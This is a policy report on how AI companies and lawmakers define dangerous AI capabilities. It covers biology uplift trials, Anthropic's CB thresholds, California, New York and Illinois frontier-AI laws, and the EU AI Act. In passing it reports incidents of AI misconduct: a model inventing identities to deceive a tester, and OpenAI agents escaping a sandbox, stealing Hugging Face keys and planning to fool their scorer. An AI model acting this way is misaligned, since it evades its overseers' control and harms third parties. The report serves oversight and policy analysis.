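*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety filters. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

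The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), an uplift ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks. It estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, even though they didn't finish more often.

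This doesn't show that the models were safe. Two more successes among the people with models would have reversed the main result, and the interval includes a large effect. If 1,000 novices each had a 5% chance of succeeding at a task, a 2.62-fold uplift would raise the expected number of successes from 50 to 131.

It doesn't show that the models were dangerous either. The interval also includes no effect, and even a negative one, since an uplift of 0.74 would mean that people did about a quarter worse with a model. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. A person who did well in the trial might still be unable to do the whole job alone.

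The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. Many participants also didn't get the most out of the models, and 40% never uploaded a picture to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models, and a trial with novices can't show how much a model would help experts.

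### How Anthropic defines CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has separate capability thresholds for novices (CB-1) and well-funded teams (CB-2). This version took effect on 8 July.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of weapon | Known chemical or biological weapons | New ones |
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
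| What the model can do | "Significantly help" them to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier, so that the team could go from design to deployment without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |

According to the footnotes to CB-2, there might be hundreds of such specialists in the world, and the comparison is with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. A new model therefore can't pass just because last year's was nearly as helpful.

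Both definitions concern capability, and neither includes a number that a test could check.

### The June 2026 judgement on Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters for biology and hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to selected partners. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, although it found this hard to establish with full confidence. It concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

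The strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from an exercise on a beneficial task. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imagined crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. The judges estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

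If specialist knowledge had no effect on the ranking, teams without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five:

3/6 × 2/5 = 20%

The result would be less likely if specialists still had an advantage, so it is some evidence that the model made up for missing expertise. But every team used the model, so the exercise doesn't show that the specialists would have won without it.

The other evidence on this side was mostly expert opinion. Reviewers called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. It also predicted the properties of unpublished variants of a harmless virus better than any other model Anthropic tested.

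Anthropic gave more weight to two weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it had poor strategic judgement. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with the plan anyway, and it underestimated how small errors add up over a long project. In another trial, five three-person teams used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, and all of their plans had critical gaps. Anthropic also argues that AI models tend to do worse in real work than in tests.

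These are reasonable grounds, but they rest on a few people's opinions of written plans. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't physically test whether the model's biological designs would work, so the experts may have overrated some designs or underrated others. The company later judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 either. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises that decision for relying on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three of them assessed help with chemical weapons.

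### "Substitute" and "end-to-end"

Anthropic could find that Mythos 5 gives dangerous help and still place it below CB-2 because the definition requires the model to *substitute* for an expert. Making an expert faster or more likely to succeed doesn't count. Suppose a hypothetical state programme already employs the right specialist and has a 5% chance of developing a new weapon. A model that raised this to 15% would triple the risk from the programme without replacing anyone.

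The words "end-to-end" also make the limit harder to reach. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, but that isn't enough if the team still needs a specialist for another stage.

Anthropic (2026) had revised this definition on 26 May, two weeks before it published the judgement, to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents, the earlier version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording considers only whether a model could replace scarce expertise and leaves out other ways it could help.

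The objection seems right. Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5 come much closer to meeting a limit based on help than one based on substitution. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the new wording, and nothing published shows that it chose the wording with this model in mind. But a company that changes a limit shortly before applying it should also say what the verdict would have been under the old one.

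Google DeepMind words its limits differently. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. This level covers roughly the same people as CB-1. Like a risk threshold, it is defined directly by harm, so a model can reach it without replacing anyone, but evaluators have to estimate how much harm would follow from the model's help.

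### What Anthropic did about the risk

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but it still added filters to Fable 5 that block requests for advanced biological research and pass them to a weaker model. It planned to give vetted researchers access to the full capabilities. It rated the risk from new weapons as low but very uncertain, and higher than for any previous model.

The filters can't protect anyone if an attacker steals the model's weights. Anthropic thinks a state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, but it doesn't believe such states are currently prioritizing this.

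Filters also help only where the company has switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. In its August 2026 risk report, the company corrected its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Separately, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its biological filters.

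### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the 2026 rewrite, explains that the first version of the policy, from 2023, worked on an "if-then" principle. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't introduce those safeguards in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

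Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended this unconditional commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model.

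Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of AI development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account, Anthropic employee Karnofsky expects critics to object to the loss of "hard commitments". He replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. Both points are true, but they don't fully answer the objection. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to break or rewrite a public promise to continue without adequate safeguards,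 and outsiders would have noticed. Now it can continue without doing either. Every other developer can make the same argument about its competitors, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither condition holds in a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to it.

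Both promises also cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that crossed CB-2 without crossing that threshold would need stronger protections, but the policy would not oblige Anthropic to stop developing it.

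## What the law counts as dangerous: three American states and the European Union

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own danger limits, described in the last two sections, and can change them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now defined danger in law and require certain incidents to be reported to a public authority. These laws still leave most of the detailed limits to developers.

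### How California's SB 53 defines danger

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first US law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year).

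The law's main concept is "catastrophic risk". This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
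- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition sets the size of the harm but, unlike the risk thresholds in the first section, not its probability. The law doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", so lawyers could argue either way about whether a 0.01% chance of 60 deaths qualifies.

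The law's threshold for harm is also much lower than the one in OpenAI's framework. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would count as a catastrophe under California law but would fall far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company that planned only for severe harm as OpenAI defines it would therefore miss some of what the law covers.

Under one exception, which deals with marginal risk, a model's output doesn't count if the same information is publicly available in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't defend a dangerous answer by saying that a competitor's model would have given it too. This keeps the baseline from rising with each new model, the problem described in the first section.

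### Critical safety incidents and the exception for tests

Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", which the law defines separately. There are four kinds:

| Kind of incident | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft | It results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | It results in harm |
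| Loss of control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" |

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer has to report before anyone is harmed. The exception for evaluations makes sense, because a developer that had to report every lie a model told in a test would have a reason to run fewer tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI, for example, built their anti-scheming tests to provoke covert actions, so those results would be exempt.

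The exception depends on the purpose of the test, not on whether the model was in a sandbox. If a model deceived its monitors during an ordinary coding test, the exception wouldn't apply. It is less clear whether it applies when a test meant to provoke one kind of deception reveals another, because "this behavior" could mean deception in general or only the kind the testers were looking for.

The deception must also be directed at the developer. Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a volunteer programmer during UK AISI's cyber tests, but this wouldn't meet the definition because the target was a stranger rather than the developer.

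A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office will publish an annual summary without names.

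### When a company's own limit becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds but must then comply with its own framework. If it doesn't, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

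This gives promises that used to be voluntary some legal force, but not much. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any "material modification". The law doesn't define that phrase, so a company could argue that a rewording like Anthropic's revision of CB-2 was a clarification and needed no justification.

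Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state could learn about a dangerous model this way before its release, but the developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it in 2026 to follow California more closely. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that "catastrophic risk" replaced the law's original term for the harm it aims to prevent. The Assembly's text of the amendment, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident as California does, including the exception for evaluations. Morrison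 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also concludes that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also repeats both definitions. The three states therefore agree on what counts as dangerous and differ mainly in what they require developers to do about it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
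|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
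| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The dates for New York come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and those for Illinois from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and the act itself.

The deadlines also start at different moments. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, and the law doesn't specify how sure the developer has to be. A company still investigating could claim in California that it hadn't discovered anything yet, which would be harder to argue in the other two states.

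New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each part of their framework, whereas California requires them only to describe their approach.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, even though, according to Skadden, the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

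The auditor can see unredacted versions of the company's published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The company may require the auditor to read this material on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements for frameworks and risk disclosures, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

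An auditor could check whether a company's monitors were running when its framework required them, and whether staff followed the rules for responding to an alert. Outsiders currently have to take the company's word for both. But the audit compares the company's conduct with its own framework. If the framework sets a capability threshold too high, the company can pass the audit while running a model that most experts would call dangerous.

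The act also leaves unclear how much of the report the state will see. It gives the emergency agency and the Attorney General access to the report "with redactions", but another provision keeps secret any unredacted copies they hold, which implies that they may sometimes have them.

### California's outside verifiers

California took a different approach to outside checks. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of that year's laws.

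The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization" if it has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and in choosing how to measure them. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

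Applicants have to state which benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. In most of the cases so far, the developer chose the test and decided what would count as a bad result. A designated verifier could make both choices instead, if the agency approves its credentials. The verifier has to be free of the developer's control, though it can accept payment at market rates. The agency can develop procedures to suspend verifiers for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

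However, no developer has to use a verifier. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as a voluntary framework. A verifier can't block a release or force a company to change a model. The main incentive to use one is legal. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use a good audit to argue that it was careful, and a plaintiff could presumably use a bad one against it. It is unknown how much weight a court would give either.

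SB 813 also refers to assessing a model "in operation". It isn't clear whether that includes an unreleased model in training or testing, which is when several of the 2026 incidents happened.

### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the models.

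The EU definition is broader than the American one in some ways, since it sets no minimum for deaths or dollars of damage and includes harm to fundamental rights. It is also vaguer, because it doesn't specify how many injuries would make an impact on the EU market "significant", while fifty-one serious injuries are enough to meet the American minimum for harm.

In practice, the first test is computing power. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer can try to rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The American states set a fixed threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and don't allow a rebuttal.

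| Hypothetical model | Training operations | American states | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized model | 3 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| Largest model | 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| Small model trained to imitate the largest | 5 × 10²⁴ | Probably not covered | Not presumed to pose systemic risk |

Maldonado criticises both numbers because computing power is an increasingly poor guide to capability. A small model can inherit much of a larger one's behaviour. New York's original law covered such models, but the 2026 amendment removed them. Newer models also do much of their computing when they answer a question rather than during training. The boundary may also cover far more models than legislators intended. Maldonado cites a projection by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 30 notable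 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The EU handles this better, at least on paper. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard moves as models improve. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities are equivalent. California's law requires officials to review its definitions every year, but they can only recommend changes to the legislature.

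### Risk tiers that the provider writes

The Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the details, and providers can follow it to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

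Signatories to the Code must always consider four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the provider defines tiers, which are measurable levels that a model might reach. The provider must base the tiers on capabilities, and can also use propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the provider plans ahead.

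The provider also writes acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether the risk at each tier is low enough to continue. It must include a safety margin and justify its choices. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must reduce it, and may have to restrict the model or hold it back.

Under this system, OpenAI could judge GPT-6.1 Astra against a tier defined by how often a model exceeds its permissions in a fixed set of tests, and decide in advance that any rate above 1% is unacceptable. That would set a published limit on conduct, which doesn't exist now. The Code allows such a tier but doesn't require it, so a provider can keep to tiers based on ability.

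The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers. They must send it their frameworks and a report on each model, including why they consider its risks acceptable. The Office can then challenge a weak criterion, which no official in the three American states has a clear power to do.

The duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

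### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act uses the word "sandbox" in a different sense. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with a public authority. It is a legal arrangement and doesn't have to involve an isolated computer. The tests can take place in real-world conditions, which the sandboxes in the rest of this report are meant to prevent.

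Companies join voluntarily, usually to get advice on how to comply with the law. Those that follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith aren't fined under the Act for mistakes made in the programme, but they remain liable for damage to other people. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company has to reduce it. If the risk can't be reduced effectively, the authority can suspend the testing temporarily or permanently.

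The Act gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one regulatory sandbox running. The 2026 amendments apparently extended the deadline to 2 August 2027.

A regulatory sandbox depends on the authority finding out about problems. OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so a supervisor relying on its reports couldn't have stopped it either. The two kinds of sandbox could still work well together. For example, before approving a test plan, an authority could require proof that the test's internet connection was closed.

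### The Hugging Face intrusion under each law

The public accounts of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face mention no deaths, no injuries and no damage close to $1 billion. The table gives the most likely answers under each law.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Did the event meet the definition of danger? | Did OpenAI have to report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Arguable for catastrophic risk, probably not for a critical safety incident | Probably not |
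| New York RAISE Act | No | Same as California | No, and probably not if the law had been in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Same as California | No, and probably not if the law had been in force |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | They define no dangerous events | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties yes, enforcement powers no | Plausibly a systemic risk | Possibly, to the AI Office |

Whether the American laws apply depends first on whether the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI hasn't published the figures for the two involved, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, but both were advanced enough that this seems likely. Being unreleased doesn't exempt the research model, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes development and use. However, SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so none was due for the research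 model.

The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk quite well. They carried out what most people would call a cyberattack, although the law doesn't define the word, and they evaded OpenAI's control. It would be hard to call the human oversight "meaningful", because nobody was watching the agents' reasoning and staff didn't know about the attack. OpenAI might disagree, since its staff had launched the test and seen earlier warnings.

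It is more doubtful whether the harm was large enough to meet the law's $1 billion threshold. Hugging Face's chief executive requested $100 million of computing resources, which is a tenth of that amount and wasn't an estimate of damage. But the definition is about risk, and the losses might have been far greater if the agents had used Hugging Face's cloud keys destructively, because many AI developers depend on the company. A court would have to decide whether more than $1 billion in damage was a foreseeable and material possibility, and the law sets no minimum probability for that.

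Even if the event revealed a catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it only if it was a critical safety incident. Two of the four kinds of incident require death or bodily injury, which rules them out. A third requires "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which most naturally means that the catastrophe has to happen. Another possible reading, that any harm is enough once a catastrophic risk has begun to materialise, would make a small theft reportable whenever it might have become a large one.

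The remaining possibility is deception. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't protect OpenAI here, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception of OpenAI. But it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense. They apparently made little effort to hide from humans, but they did plan to fool the scorer, and a scorer that checks for cheating could count as monitoring. A prosecutor would also have to show that this deception, rather than the break-in, demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

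If the event did count, the deadlines would have depended on when OpenAI learned enough about it. If counted from 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face's keys among the agents' files, California's deadline would have been 4 August. The other two laws, had they been in force, would have required a report by 23 July. OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July wouldn't have replaced a report to the state.

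New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operating in the state. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, so it is probably covered. The research model would be covered only if OpenAI had developed or run it at least partly in New York, and the location of its computers isn't public.

In the EU, the Code lists both cyberattacks and loss of control, so a regulator could reasonably treat the event as evidence of systemic risk. The duty to report depends on whether it was a "serious incident", which the Act limits to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of the code might count as serious harm to property, and any personal data in the stolen files might involve fundamental rights. The Code is clearer. It gives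 signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to their model, including a cyberattack, so OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July. But the Act's definition doesn't mention cyberattacks, so it is uncertain whether a breach that caused none of the listed harms has to be reported.

The research model causes another difficulty because the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to stay in a sandbox, but it ended up on real servers, and the Act doesn't address a test that becomes real by accident. OpenAI couldn't rely on the exemption for every agent, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released. The Code also expects signatories to manage risks during development. The Commission gained the power to impose fines about three weeks after the attack. It presumably couldn't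 punish a failure that was over by then, but it could now demand information about risks that remain.

California's strongest case against OpenAI might not depend on a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misaligned conduct before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with its monitors switched off. If the models were rated High, and if OpenAI uses this framework to comply with SB 53, the Attorney General could argue that OpenAI broke its own rules. OpenAI could answer that a capability test doesn't count as internal use under the framework. The framework doesn't settle whether it does, and OpenAI can rewrite the framework before anyone takes the question to court.

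## Who should set the limit: the Seoul commitments and the proposals since

The laws in the last section leave developers to write most of their own limits. Sixteen companies had already promised to do this in May 2024, when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai from China and Samsung Electronics from South Korea. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations had joined by February 2025.

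### What the companies promised in Seoul

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If a company can't keep the risk below a threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model. The thresholds can be based on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

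The companies also agreed to explain how they chose these thresholds and to define them with "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, so their home government is the US government, although an attack carried out with their models could hurt people anywhere. Each company decides whom to trust and when asking a government is appropriate, so it could keep this promise with very little consultation.

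Several of the largest signatories have published frameworks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) lists Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI among them, but criticises the frameworks for unclear methods and reasoning and for a lack of real accountability to outsiders.

The companies have done less well on the other promises. It is often hard to tell whether a model has breached a threshold, since neither OpenAI's Critical level nor Anthropic's CB-2 includes a number. Anthropic's 2026 policy lets the company continue without adequate safeguards in some close races, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to stop. However, the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons.

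Governments have contributed mainly by testing models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that succeeded about half the time. This helped OpenAI make the product safer, but finding flaws does not determine how much risk is acceptable. In the programme for its *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, UK AISI was still asking what opportunities outsiders have to contribute to the frameworks.

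### Five candidates for the job

Developers have a practical advantage in setting the limit, because they know best what their models can do and how people use them. The objection is that this makes them judges of their own products. Newman and colleagues point out that makers of food and medicines can't be the only judges of whether their products are safe. They find it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to set its threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar objection to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed that AI companies slow down. Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

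Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. A defender of the developers could cite these decisions as evidence that they sometimes act against their own immediate interests, though OpenAI, at least, gave up fairly little.

An industry body could reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution by holding all its members to the same limit. Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) includes a version of this, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that passing laws takes time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime.

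Newman and colleagues don't consider such bodies independent, because the leading developers fund them almost entirely. The members may also settle on whatever limit the least careful of them will accept. Amodei partly answers this objection by proposing that outside evaluators check whether companies keep to the standards. He concedes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

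Newman and colleagues want universities, public-interest researchers and other independent groups to help with choosing the thresholds as well as with verification. They cite a survey in which AI experts rated intolerable risk thresholds among the best measures for reducing systemic risk. Some of those experts added that the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties chose them.

Evaluators depend on the company for access to its models and often for money. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have access and funding. That would help, but a research organisation that can estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster still has no obvious right to decide what likelihood everyone else should accept.

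Governments have a much better claim to set the limit, and Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Amodei also wants a strong regulator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he calls for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as US aviation authorities inspect aircraft. In November he then proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

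The main objection to regulators is that they are slow and know less about the models than the companies do. Amodei describes the policy apparatus as "slow and rickety". Koessler and colleagues give two reasons to think this matters less than it seems. Governments have intelligence about potential attackers and society's weak points that companies lack. A regulator can also state how much risk is acceptable and leave companies to work out how to stay within that limit, so it doesn't have to rewrite its rules whenever the technology changes. The regulator still needs enough expertise to check the companies' estimates.

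Without a limit fixed in advance, a government can only respond to what has already happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face intrusion four months earlier was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The last possibility is for the public to decide, or for countries to agree on a limit together. The argument for this is that the people who would bear the risk live all over the world. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds. None appears to have followed. Countries would also have to verify that others were complying. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei acknowledges this problem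 in his own proposal for global coordination.

People also disagree about how much money a saved life is worth, how much weight future generations deserve and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already answer these questions implicitly whenever they release a model. Consulting the public, as US nuclear regulators have done, would at least make the answers visible.

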